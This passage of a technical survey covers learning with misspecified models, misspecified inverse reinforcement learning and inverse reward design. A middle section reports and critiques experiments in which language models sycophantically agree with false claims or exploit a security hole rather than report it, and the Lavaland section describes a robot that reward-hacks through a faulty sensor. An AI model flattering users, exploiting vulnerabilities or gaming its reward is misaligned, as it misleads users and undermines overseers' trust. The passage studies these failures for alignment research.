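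A bad prior does far less harm to a learner that only predicts than to one that acts. Leike and Hutter note that a learner that only predicts a computable sequence makes a limited number of errors, and that a different choice of universal prior changes this limit only by a constant. No such result holds for an agent that acts, because a bad prior also determines what the agent observes.

Leike and Hutter suggest adding deliberate exploration, or making the agent optimistic about what it has not tried. Thompson sampling already explores to some extent. With the weights above, it would act on the ordinary mixture about once in a hundred draws and soon discover that the lift is harmless. If the weight on the ordinary mixture were one in a billion, it would hardly ever act on it. Exploration can also be harmful, because some worlds contain irreversible traps, and an agent that tests whether a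 trap is real will fall into it if it is.

### Beliefs that depend on the agent's own actions

By Berk's theorem, a learner's beliefs converge on the closest hypothesis it considers when the true one is not among them. The theorem assumes that the learner's beliefs don't affect the data it receives. But an agent's beliefs affect its data through its actions, so the closest hypothesis can change as the agent's behaviour changes.

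Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe the resting points of this loop. For a single agent, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a policy and a belief that satisfy two conditions:

- The policy is optimal given the belief.
- The belief gives probability only to the models with the smallest average KL divergence from the truth, where the average weights each action by how often the policy takes it.

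Esponda and Pouzo proved that if a Bayesian learner's behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They did not prove that it must converge, or that a learner who optimises exactly can reach every such equilibrium.

One example is an instructor who praises or criticises students and then watches them perform again. Suppose scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a student's successive scores are unrelated. At first the instructor criticises every score below 0 and praises every score above it. The criticised scores average about −0.8 and the scores that follow them average 0, so the instructor concludes that criticism raises performance by 0.8. By the same reasoning, praise seems to lower it by 0.8. The instructor's model does not allow for regression to the mean, so more teaching never corrects the mistake and even makes matters worse, because the instructor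 now criticises some performances that were slightly better than average.

The parcel robot can get into a similar loop on a slippery floor. Its designer assumed that the chance of slipping, q, is the same at both of its speeds, but the robot actually slips on 5% of slow trips and 50% of fast ones. A fast trip earns 10 points and a slip on it loses 20, so the robot values fast driving at 10 − 20q. A slow trip earns 6 points and a slip on it loses 10, so the robot values slow driving at 6 − 10q. The two values are equal at q = 0.4, so the robot drives fast when its estimate of q is below 0.4 and slowly when it is above.

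If the robot starts with 100 slow trips and slips on five of them, it estimates q at 0.05. Fast driving now looks worth 9 points and slow driving 5.5, so it speeds up and begins to slip on half its trips. Its overall slip rate takes about 350 fast trips to climb to 0.4. The robot then slows down, the slip rate falls, and it speeds up again. In the long run it drives fast on a share f of its trips, where

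0.5f + 0.05(1 − f) = 0.4,

which gives f ≈ 0.78. A fast trip is really worth 10 − 20 × 0.5 = 0 points and a slow one 6 − 10 × 0.05 = 5.5, so the robot averages about 1.2 points per trip. Always driving slowly would earn 5.5. The robot has plenty of data on both speeds and explores both constantly, but its safe slow trips keep making fast driving look safer than it is.

A designer who noticed the slips might double the penalty for slipping at high speed from 20 to 40. The robot would then drive fast on about 19% of its trips, which is better but still wrong. The penalty would have to exceed 90, more than four times the real harm of a slip, before the robot always drove slowly. Giving the robot a separate slip rate for each speed would solve the problem with the penalty left at 20.

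The false assumption produces observable prediction errors. At q = 0.4 the robot expects 2 points from a trip at either speed, but it averages 0 at one speed and 5.5 at the other. Bayesian updating does not use this discrepancy, because it only compares the hypotheses on its list with one another. To correct the error, someone has to check the predictions separately for each action and then change the list.

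### Beliefs that never settle

The robot could reach a stable estimate because q could take any value. With a short list of models, a learner's beliefs may keep swinging between them forever. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) worked out when this happens to a Thompson sampler with two actions and two models, where one or both models may be wrong. If the models recommend different actions, the outcome depends on which model better fits the data from each action.

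In what Dai and colleagues call the self-confirming regime, each model fits better on data from the action it recommends. For example, a shop might earn 5 a day at a high price and 7 at a low one. One of its models predicts 5 at the high price and 2 at the low price, while the other predicts 3 and 7. If early sales favour the first model, the shop charges the high price, earns the predicted 5, and becomes ever surer of that model. It then keeps earning 2 a day less than it could. If early sales had favoured the second model, the shop would have settled on the low price.

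In the self-defeating regime, each model fits worse than the other on data from the action that is best if that model is true. This would happen to the parcel robot if it considered only two slip rates, 20% and 60%. When it believes the rate is 20%, it drives fast and slips on half its trips, which is closer to 60%. When it believes the rate is 60%, it drives slowly and hardly ever slips, which is closer to 20%. Its beliefs never converge, but the share of time they spend at each level does. Because the evidence for the two models must balance in the long run, a Thompson sampler would drive fast on about 75% of trips.

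In the remaining regime, one model fits better whichever action the learner takes, and the posterior converges to that model. The learner then chooses the right action only if the best action under that model is also the best in reality. A model can be closer to the truth in KL divergence and still be wrong about which action is best.

When the learner settles on a model that recommends the wrong action, or never settles, its total regret grows in proportion to time. Dai and colleagues also studied longer lists of models, treating the posterior as a point that moves randomly through the space of beliefs. They asked whether it tends to return to the interior or drifts to the edge, where some models have lost all their weight. Under mild symmetry conditions, it becomes harder for every model to keep some weight as the list grows. They therefore expect learners with many models to settle on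 one of them or to swing among a few.

### Sycophancy and deception as stable mistakes

Xu and colleagues apply this theory to language models using Berk–Nash rationalizability, a broader notion than equilibrium that also covers behaviour that never settles. To find the rationalizable actions, we start with all actions and keep only those that are optimal under at least one belief that best fits the data from some mix of the actions still on the list. We repeat this until no more actions are removed. Xu and colleagues call a system safe if no unsafe action remains.

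Their account of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, has the same form as the example of the slipping robot. A language model can either agree with a user's false claim or correct it, and its goal is the user's approval. It assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. It therefore cannot represent a user who usually approves of both.

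Suppose users approve of 60% of agreements and 90% of corrections, but a model assumes that the two rates sum to 100%. If it always agrees, it gets 60% approval, estimates that corrections would get only 40%, and keeps agreeing. If it always corrects, its 90% approval leads it to estimate that agreeing would get 10%, so it keeps correcting. Both behaviors are Berk–Nash equilibria, and the model ends up always agreeing, the worse of the two, if it starts out agreeing more than 80% of the time.

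If users approve of only 20% of agreements and 40% of corrections, whichever behaviour the model adopts makes the other look better, so it switches back and forth. Honesty is the only behaviour that lasts when users approve of more than half of corrections and less than half of agreements. A learner that knew both approval rates would be honest whenever corrections earned more approval than agreements. Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to hallucination, replacing agreement with fluent falsehood and correction with plain truth.

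Xu and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the sycophancy test, a simulated user made false claims, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct them. The researchers prompted the model to maximise a satisfaction score and showed it its last ten choices with their scores. They set in advance how often the user would approve of each choice, tried 100 combinations of these two rates, and ran each combination for 50 steps with ten random seeds.

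The models rarely agreed with false claims when approval was high for corrections and low for agreement. They switched most often when both rates were low, and their behaviour varied widely between runs when both were high. These results fit the theory, but much simpler explanations would also fit most of them. For example, a rule that involves no beliefs could repeat the last choice after approval and change it after disapproval. With approval rates of 20% for agreeing and 40% for correcting, this rule switches on 69% of steps. With rates of 10% and 90%, it agrees only 10% of the time. When both rates are high, any learner that repeats whatever has worked can keep agreeing because it never tries the alternative.

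The theory's distinctive assumption is that approval for agreeing lowers the model's estimate of approval for correcting. Xu and colleagues measured how often the models agreed and how often they switched, but neither measure tests that assumption directly. The models' weights also stayed fixed, so the experiment shows how they react to a history in the prompt but provides little evidence about how sycophancy arises in training.

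The deception test was a game in which a model could exploit a security hole or report it. Exploiting earned 100 points if it went undetected and −100 if the model was caught, while reporting always earned 10. Exploiting therefore pays only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. In the theory, the agent can believe only values within a certain range:

| Range of risks the agent can believe | Predicted long-run behaviour when the true risk is above 45% |
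|---|---|
| Entirely below 45% | Always exploits, whatever happens |
| Includes values on both sides of 45% | Reporting is stable, but exploiting remains rationalizable because an agent that only reports never learns the risk |
| Entirely above 45% | Always reports |

The experiment reproduced the top and bottom rows almost perfectly. Models in the overconfident condition kept exploiting even when they were caught every time, and models in the pessimistic condition reported even when there was no risk. However, Xu and colleagues had written these beliefs into the prompts. They told models in the overconfident condition that the risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", so a model that kept exploiting was following its instructions.

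In the mixed condition, the prompt told the model to use the observed frequency of being caught, limited to between 10% and 60%. Exploitation became rarer as the true risk rose, but often continued when it was above 45%. The ten-step history may explain part of this, since a model that reported ten times in a row no longer had any record of having been caught.

The mathematics is sound for agents that have the assumed beliefs, and the deception test shows that language models can act out such beliefs when told to. Neither shows that language models hold these beliefs unprompted. This matters for the remedy Xu and colleagues propose, which is to design agents that cannot represent the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. The designer would need to find those beliefs inside the system and know the risk threshold, which depends on the stakes. If a successful exploit earned 1,000 points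 instead of 100, exploiting would be worthwhile at any risk below 90%, so an agent that could not believe in a risk below 50% would no longer be safe. An agent that always assumes a high risk also misses the gains from harmless actions.

### Giving the evidence less weight

A more modest remedy leaves the models alone and makes the learner update more cautiously. Instead of multiplying the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each hypothesis, the learner multiplies it by the likelihood raised to a power η between 0 and 1:

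posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. Statisticians call the resulting distribution a tempered or generalised posterior.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple case where this helps a great deal. They tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to noise centered on zero. On tails, they set both x and y to zero. The learner's hypotheses were polynomials of up to degree 50, including the correct curve, the flat line y = 0. The learner's only mistake was to assume equal noise everywhere, when about half the points had none.

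The flat line was the closest hypothesis in KL divergence, but as data accumulated in the experiments, ordinary Bayesian updating moved the posterior to increasingly complicated curves that predicted y badly. The theorems on convergence to the closest hypothesis rely on conditions that can fail even in an ordinary regression. A mixture of many wrong curves can assign higher probability to the data than any single curve can, because the curves agree near x = 0 and spread out elsewhere, which imitates the uneven noise. Bayesian updating therefore favors the mixture, even though its average curve is far from the flat line.

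Grünwald and van Ommen chose η with a method called SafeBayes, which finds the value that would have given the best predictions of each data point from the points before it. In an example with 100 data points, it chose η of about 0.4, and the fitted curve stayed close to the flat line. SafeBayes clearly outperformed ordinary Bayesian updating when the model was wrong and did almost as well when the model was right. Treating η as an unknown with its own prior did not work because it left η too high.

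Tempering helps less with the errors described earlier. The robot that considered only two lift failure rates, both wrong, favored one of them by about 1,260 to 1 after 100 trips. With η = 0.4 the odds would be about 17 to 1, which is more reasonable, but they would reach 1,260 to 1 after 250 trips. SafeBayes would probably not lower η here, because it does so mainly when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, and this posterior concentrates quickly on the wrong answer. Tempering would not help the robot on the slippery floor either, since q = 0.4 remains its best-fitting estimate for any η above zero.

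The learner's actions also did not affect the data in Grünwald and van Ommen's work, so their results do not cover an agent whose mistakes affect the evidence it sees. Such an agent needs either a model class that can express the relevant difference, such as a separate slip rate for each speed, or a way to plan without requiring any one hypothesis to describe the world completely. Infra-Bayesian agents attempt the second approach.

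## Inferring goals from people with a wrong model of people

A designer who cannot write down the true reward can let the agent infer it from people's behaviour. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it reverses the usual task of finding a policy for a given reward. An agent can also treat a reward that its designer wrote as evidence about the true one. Some engineers use IRL only to imitate an expert, and then it hardly matters whether the inferred reward is what the expert cares about. But it matters a great deal if the agent is supposed to serve a person's wishes in situations the person never demonstrated.

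### From behaviour to reward

An IRL algorithm starts with a record of states and the actions that a person took in them. Its designer also supplies a behavioural model, a rule that gives the policy a person would follow for any reward they might have. For each candidate reward, the algorithm works out what the model predicts, and it favours the rewards whose predictions match the record. In Bayesian form,

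P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The behavioural model supplies every factor after the prior P(R), so an error in the model enters the calculation again with each observation, and more data does not reduce its effect.

The three standard behavioural models all assume the person is more or less rational. We can describe them using Q*(s, a), the return a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

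Under the optimality model, the person always takes an action with the highest Q*. If the person makes one mistake, the learner therefore rules out the true reward.

Under the Boltzmann-rational model, better actions are more likely but mistakes happen:

P(a | s) = e^{βQ*(s, a)} / Σ_b e^{βQ*(s, b)},

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. With β = 0 the choice is random. With β = 2, a person facing two actions picks the one that is better by 1 point 88% of the time.

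Under the maximal causal entropy model, the person maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ) + αH(π(sₜ)))],

where H, the entropy, measures how random the person's choice is in each state, and α is the weight on that randomness. Such a person likes to keep options open. Suppose one road leads to a single route worth 10 points and another leads to ten routes worth 9.9 each. With α = 1 and no discounting, the second road is worth 9.9 + ln 10 ≈ 12.2, so this person usually takes it, while a Boltzmann-rational person slightly favours the first.

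### A procrastinator who seems not to care

In an essay on IRL with wrong models, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. She loses 1 point for working and earns a reward R for finishing, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. The learner watches whether she works or relaxes and tries to infer R.

Suppose R is really 2.5 and arrives the day after she works, but Alice discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything t days away by 1 + t. Working today looks worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow looks worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she puts it off. She makes the same comparison every morning and works only on the ninth day, which is the last day she can.

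Suppose a Boltzmann learner with β = 2 compares R = 2.5 with R = 0. If R were 2.5, a Boltzmann-rational person would lose almost nothing by waiting a day, since she could work the next day instead, so the probability of waiting on each day is about 50% under the model. If R were 0, working would lose a point, and the probability of waiting is 88%. The evidence favours R = 0 by 30 to 1 after six days of waiting and by 93 to 1 after eight. Alice's working on the ninth day is eight times as likely if R is 2.5, but the learner still favours R = 0 by about 12 to 1, which would mean that she does not care about the paper she has just written.

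In Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, the learner also had to infer how noisy Alice's choices were. After six days it was very confident that the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished the task on the last day, the learner attributed the whole sequence of choices to noise and returned to roughly its prior estimate. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she did not care about the task.

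A learner's wrong model of a person's irrationality hinders goal inference more than the irrationality itself. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various kinds of irrationality in random decision problems and a driving task. They inferred rewards once with the correct model of the irrationality and once with a Boltzmann model with β fixed at 10. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did, and some kinds made inference easier. In one example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because they cannot see a distant one. The Boltzmann learner infers that the distant reward can't be much bigger than the nearby one.

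### Accurate predictions from the wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans argue that an inferred reward can predict a person's actions well and still be wrong about their values. Their example is someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions. A theory that identifies the real goal could predict all of them, but if it is slightly wrong about how the plan works and misses two days, it predicts only 98%, and a check of predictive accuracy would favor the wrong theory.

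The details of someone's behaviour may not reveal their goal, even though people study for an exam differently from how they read for fun. Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to expect that such details would help, but they point to language modelling, where simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure, even though linguists had good reasons to expect the opposite. The details that depend on the deeper structure may be too rare to affect a model's predictive accuracy.

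A learner can make the same kind of mistake about what a person knows or can do. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. Freedman, Shah and Dragan study learners that are wrong about the options a person was choosing from in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. If the lift was locked and a person took the stairs, a learner that thinks the lift was available will conclude that they prefer the stairs.

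Testing predictions in new situations would expose some of these errors. A learner that thinks our student enjoys boredom will wrongly predict that they ignore a short cut to the goal. The test would not expose the error in Steinhardt and Evans's last example. Bob is a smoker who would go on smoking in almost any circumstances, even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour very well, yet we would not want an assistant to keep offering him cigarettes. People use what they know about addiction to conclude that Bob is addicted, and a learner cannot get that knowledge from any amount of data about his choices.

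### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that preferring simple explanations would not lead a learner to the true account of a person. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They assume the learner knows the person's policy perfectly in every situation, so the failure cannot come from a lack of data.

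Any reward then fits the policy when paired with a suitable planner. Everitt and colleagues' theorem on corrupted rewards also applies here, so without further assumptions no agent can guarantee regret below half of the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then give three absurd explanations that fit any policy:

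- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces this policy whatever the reward.
- The person earns a point for doing exactly what they do in each state, and maximises immediate reward.
- The person loses a point for doing exactly what they do, and minimises immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits must contain the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces it. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each absurd explanation consists of that program plus a few lines, which puts it close to the minimum. (The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language in which some favoured explanation is a single character.)

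By the same reasoning, every explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple, which we get by reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner work against whatever reward it receives. For example, the explanation that Alice wants a finished paper but procrastinates is hardly simpler than the explanation that she dreads a finished paper and systematically acts against her own wishes.

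Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the account people would endorse is longer than the absurd ones. The endorsed account has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. The policy alone does not determine this, because people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, judge the rationality of the same behaviour differently. The result about opposites does not depend on this argument, and it is enough to show that a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish someone's goals from the reverse of those goals.

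People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think a few of them might be enough to infer people's goals. They give the example of a poker player who calls a bet. She may want the money and believe the odds justify calling, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and take his confident manner as a sign that he has the better hand. An observer could use the details of how she reached her decision to tell these explanations apart, but only if they knew what each step in her thinking stood for.

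### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

A designer who accepts that a behavioural model is necessary will want to know how wrong it can be. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact answer for the three standard models. Let the person's true reward be R\* and let their behaviour follow a rule g, while the learner assumes a rule f. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward R_h for which

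f(R_h) = g(R\*),

so that its model reproduces exactly what it sees. Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if every such R_h is equivalent to R\*. They also require that f would find an equivalent reward if it were correct, and that g never produces behaviour that f rules out.

R_h and R\* can be equivalent in two senses. The weaker requires that they have the same optimal policies, and the stronger that they rank all policies in the same order.

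| Model the learner assumes | Errors tolerated if R_h need only have the right optimal policies | Errors tolerated if R_h must rank all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the model fails even when it is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong α |

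The optimality model is fragile because optimal behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much. The Boltzmann model tolerates a lot of noise. Suppose three options are worth 10, 5 and 0 to a person who picks them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. A learner using the Boltzmann model correctly infers that the first option is best, but wrongly ranks the third above the second. It will choose the best option for this person while the first is available, and the worse of the remaining two if it isn't.

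However, the best action must be the person's most likely one in every state. Alice breaks this condition on eight days out of nine. Anyone whose bias is strong enough to make a wrong action their usual choice also breaks it. The Boltzmann model therefore tolerates erratic mistakes much better than consistent ones.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor γ or wrong transition probabilities, even under the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate found the discounting result surprising, since researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. They expected a nearly correct γ to give a nearly correct reward, but could not express this with their definition, which counts two rewards as either equivalent or not.

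### How large the error can be

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the error with a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. The calculation removes differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as potential-based shaping, then rescales both rewards to the same length and halves the ordinary distance between them. The resulting distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for almost any two rewards picked at random.

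Measured with this distance, an inferred reward can fit the behaviour perfectly and still be at least about 0.5 from the true reward, however small the error in γ or in the transition probabilities.

A small error in a learner's model of a person can lead an agent to accept something the person would refuse. Consider a person who turns down an investment that costs 991 points now and pays 1,000 one step later. At their discount factor of 0.99, the investment is worth −991 + 990 = −1. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 can explain the refusal equally well with a cost of 981, because −981 + 980 is also −1. If an agent later plans with the inferred cost and the correct discount factor, it values the investment at −981 + 990 = 9 and accepts it. The error of 0.01 reverses the decision because it multiplies a large payoff that the cost almost cancels. Errors in transition probabilities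 have the same effect on gambles whose large prizes and large penalties nearly balance.

Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed policy, which any learner with limited data will make. They prove that for any behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann and causal entropy models, an arbitrarily small error can lead to an inferred reward whose distance from the true reward is arbitrarily close to 1. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses an option 50.25% of the time if it is better than the alternative by 0.01 points, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred preference.

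Such a mistake may be harmless, since a person who is nearly indifferent between the options loses little when an agent picks the wrong one. The distance does not reflect this because it rescales every reward. But a very erratic person with a lot at stake would also split their choices almost evenly, and the learner cannot tell the two people apart from their choices alone.

These are worst-case results, because a single pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate accept that inference might still work for most rewards. They suggest restricting the set of rewards the learner considers so that it excludes such pairs, provided the true reward stays in the set.

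### When a better model of people gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they first prove that a small bias in behaviour, if an adversary chooses it, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

A single choice between two options shows why. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that the gap in value between the options is the logarithm of the ratio of their choice probabilities. If a person picks the worse option once in a thousand times, the inferred gap is 6.9 points. If a slight aversion lowers that to once in a billion, their behaviour changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the inferred gap rises to 20.7. The inferred gap grows without limit as the probability of picking the worse option approaches zero.

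Hong and colleagues then assume strong log-concavity, which excludes this situation. Roughly, the log-likelihood of the record has to fall at least as fast as (c/2) × distance² as a candidate reward moves away from the one that fits best, for some constant c above zero. Behaviour then pins the reward down, and the error obeys

(distance between inferred and true reward)² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the KL divergence of the model's predictions, given the true reward, from the person's actual behaviour. The reason is that the best-fitting reward can beat the true one by at most D in average log-likelihood, and by assumption a reward far from the best fit would lose by more than that.

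In the example with two options, suppose the learner knows that the gap is at most 3 points in either direction. Then c is about 0.045, and a divergence of 0.001 limits the error to 0.21 points. If the gap could be as large as 20 points, c would be about two billionths and the bound would be useless.

Hong and colleagues apply their result to people who misjudge how the world responds to their actions and to learners with the wrong discount factor. In both cases, a smaller mistake gives a smaller bound on the reward error. They tested the theory in a gridworld, in Lunar Lander (a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft), and on behaviour recorded from ten people. More accurate models of the person gave more accurate rewards, which supported the theory. Ten people and two simple environments are limited evidence, though. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues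 leave open whether strong log-concavity holds in typical problems.

This is consistent with the theorems of 2024 because the two sets of results concern different collections of rewards. In the investment example, the learner's error about the cost is the payoff multiplied by the error in γ, or 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 points. If the learner knew that the payoff was 10, the error would be 0.1. Hong and colleagues' bound covers cases like this, in which the error in the inferred reward is proportional to the error in the model of the person and the learner knows the scale of the rewards. Skalse and Abate let the payoff take any value, so no single bound can hold. If the learner has to infer both cost and payoff, it can also raise them together without changing the predicted behaviour. The likelihood is then flat in that direction, c is zero, and strong log-concavity fails.

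The two papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the plain distance between rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that two rewards can be very close by this measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders, as the preferences of 0.01 and −0.01 do.

Hong and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds only if the designer's set of candidate rewards contains the true reward and is narrow enough for behaviour to identify it. Improving the model of the person helps only once the set meets both conditions.

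### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

When the true reward is not among those an ordinary Bayesian learner considers, the learner still favours one of them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a robot arm that can instead detect when none of its hypotheses explains what a person is doing.

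Their method uses the Boltzmann model but treats β as unknown. The robot keeps a joint belief about β and the person's objective θ, which is a list of weights on features such as the distance between a cup and the table. The overall size of the weights must be fixed, because doubling them all would have the same effect as doubling β. The belief moves towards a high β and a particular θ if that θ makes the person's behaviour look nearly optimal, and towards low values of β if the behaviour looks random under every θ. At β = 0, every θ predicts the same random behaviour, so the robot keeps its prior over θ.

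In one example, the arm's possible objectives were based on three features: efficiency of movement, closeness to the table, and distance from a laptop. When a person guided the arm to keep the cup near the table, it identified the right objective with fairly high confidence despite the person's unsteady hand. When the person instead guided it to keep the cup away from their body, which was not among the features, its belief was spread almost evenly over all the objectives and concentrated on the lowest values of β.

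Corrections during a task require a faster calculation. The robot compares the force of a push with the smallest force that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Suppose a person pushes with a force of 5 units and the arm moves closer to the table. If the smallest force that would have brought it that much closer was 4.9 units, the person was probably correcting its distance from the table. If 1 unit would have been enough, most of the effort went into something the robot does not represent. The estimate of β is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of the two forces, so it is about 24 times lower in the second case.

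Bobu and colleagues tested this with a person who wanted a mug kept upright and a robot that could represent only distance from the table. With a fixed β, the arm interpreted each correction as being about that distance and began to oscillate. With an estimated β, it mostly ignored the corrections and moved smoothly, but it still had not learned to keep the mug upright. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop and ask, or dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing it prevents the robot from learning something false, but would be dangerous if the person were trying to prevent an accident.

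The method detects a wrong model only when the fit is poor, and a wrong hypothesis may fit well. Bobu and colleagues warn that this becomes more likely as the set of hypotheses grows, because a richer set can explain almost any single action. The robot then needs many varied observations before every hypothesis fails to explain some of them. A consistent human bias can mislead it for just as long. For eight days Alice behaves exactly as someone who does not care about her paper would, so a learner that estimates β would be confident and wrong. The fit becomes poor only when she works on the ninth day.

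## Treating the written reward as evidence of what was meant

Writing a reward function is a form of human behaviour, so an agent can interpret it with a behavioural model, much as it would a demonstration. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) models a designer who has certain environments in mind, tries out rewards, and stops once the agent behaves well in those environments. The finished reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants there, but poor evidence about anything those environments did not contain.

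Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an agent interpreting its written reward to a listener who takes "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are. The agent considers what other rewards the designer could have written, just as the listener considers what else the speaker could have said.

### From the proxy to a posterior

In inverse reward design (IRD), each route has features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φ. The central assumption is that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour, by the true reward, in the training environment:

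P(v | w) = e^{β w·φ(v)} / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ_u e^{β w·φ(u)}.

Here w stands for the true weights, v for the weights the designer wrote, and φ(v) for the average features of the agent's behaviour when it optimises v in the training environment. The sum runs over every reward u that the designer could have written, and β measures how well the designer chooses. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

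P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × e^{β w·φ(v)} / Z(w).

Suppose the training map offers a road and a short cut that saves 4 points of travel time but crosses a patch of grass. The designer's proxy sends the robot by road. If the true penalty for crossing the grass is 0, the road is 4 points worse than the short cut, and if the penalty is 10, the road is 6 points better. Suppose also that β is 0.5 and that half of the possible proxies lead to each route. The designer's choice is then about eight times as likely if the penalty is 10 as if it is 0, so the robot learns that the designer probably dislikes driving on grass.

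If the training map has no lava, the robot keeps its initial beliefs about lava, even if the designer's file gives lava a weight of 0. Every proxy then leads to a route without lava, so the formula always multiplies the true weight on lava by zero. The designer's choice is therefore equally likely whether that weight is −10, 0 or +10.

Z(w) stops the agent from favouring rewards that score every behaviour highly. If a candidate reward adds 100 points to every route, the numerator grows enormously, but Z(w) grows by the same factor. Z(w) is hard to compute because the designer could have written infinitely many rewards, and the agent has to solve a planning problem to find out how each would make it behave.

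One approximation is to sample a limited number of alternative rewards. Another compares the proxy's behaviour with all the possible routes ξ instead of with the behaviour that other proxies would produce:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × [e^{w·φ(v)} / Σ_ξ e^{w·φ(ξ)}]^β.

The expression in brackets is the probability that a standard method for learning from demonstrations would assign to one demonstration with features φ(v). Raising it to the power β has the same effect as seeing that demonstration β times. So the agent works out how the proxy would make it behave in the training environment, then infers a reward as if a person had demonstrated that behaviour β times. β is higher when the agent trusts the designer more.

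### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a simulated grid that a robot crosses to reach a target. The true reward favours getting there quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared the share of runs that entered lava for two robots, one that took the proxy reward literally and one that inferred a posterior over rewards, drew a sample from it, and planned for the worst reward in the sample.

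In the side-effect version, the robot could recognise all four kinds of terrain, and the researchers picked the proxy's weights at random. The literal robot drove through lava if lava's random weight made that worthwhile. The IRD robot entered lava less often because it had no evidence that the weight was right.

Another version tested reward hacking with two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, the first registered lava as grass and the second registered it as a target. A literal robot whose proxy reward relied on the second sensor headed for the lava. The IRD robot treated a reward based on the first sensor as equally likely, since it would have produced the same behaviour in training. It therefore preferred targets that both sensors recognised.

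Real robots can rarely detect lava directly, so the researchers also tried a version in which the robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. They made the proxy by fitting a linear formula to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, with intended rewards of 0.1, −0.2 and 1. Because the examples included no lava, the formula gave lava an arbitrary value. Other formulas would produce the same behaviour in training but give lava a low value, so the posterior included them and the robot avoided lava about as well as before.

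All the methods did worse when the proxy rewarded the output of a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier was quite likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The labels are also a nonlinear function of the 50 numbers, which made it harder for the IRD robot to find linear weights that explained the training behaviour and to estimate its uncertainty about those weights. This version is probably the closest to practice, since many robots act on the output of a classifier.

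The experiments show that IRD can make a robot avoid lava without anyone mentioning lava. But the measure favours caution, because a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The only new terrain in the experiments was harmful, so the results do not show what the robot loses by avoiding harmless new things.

### Why the agent must also plan cautiously

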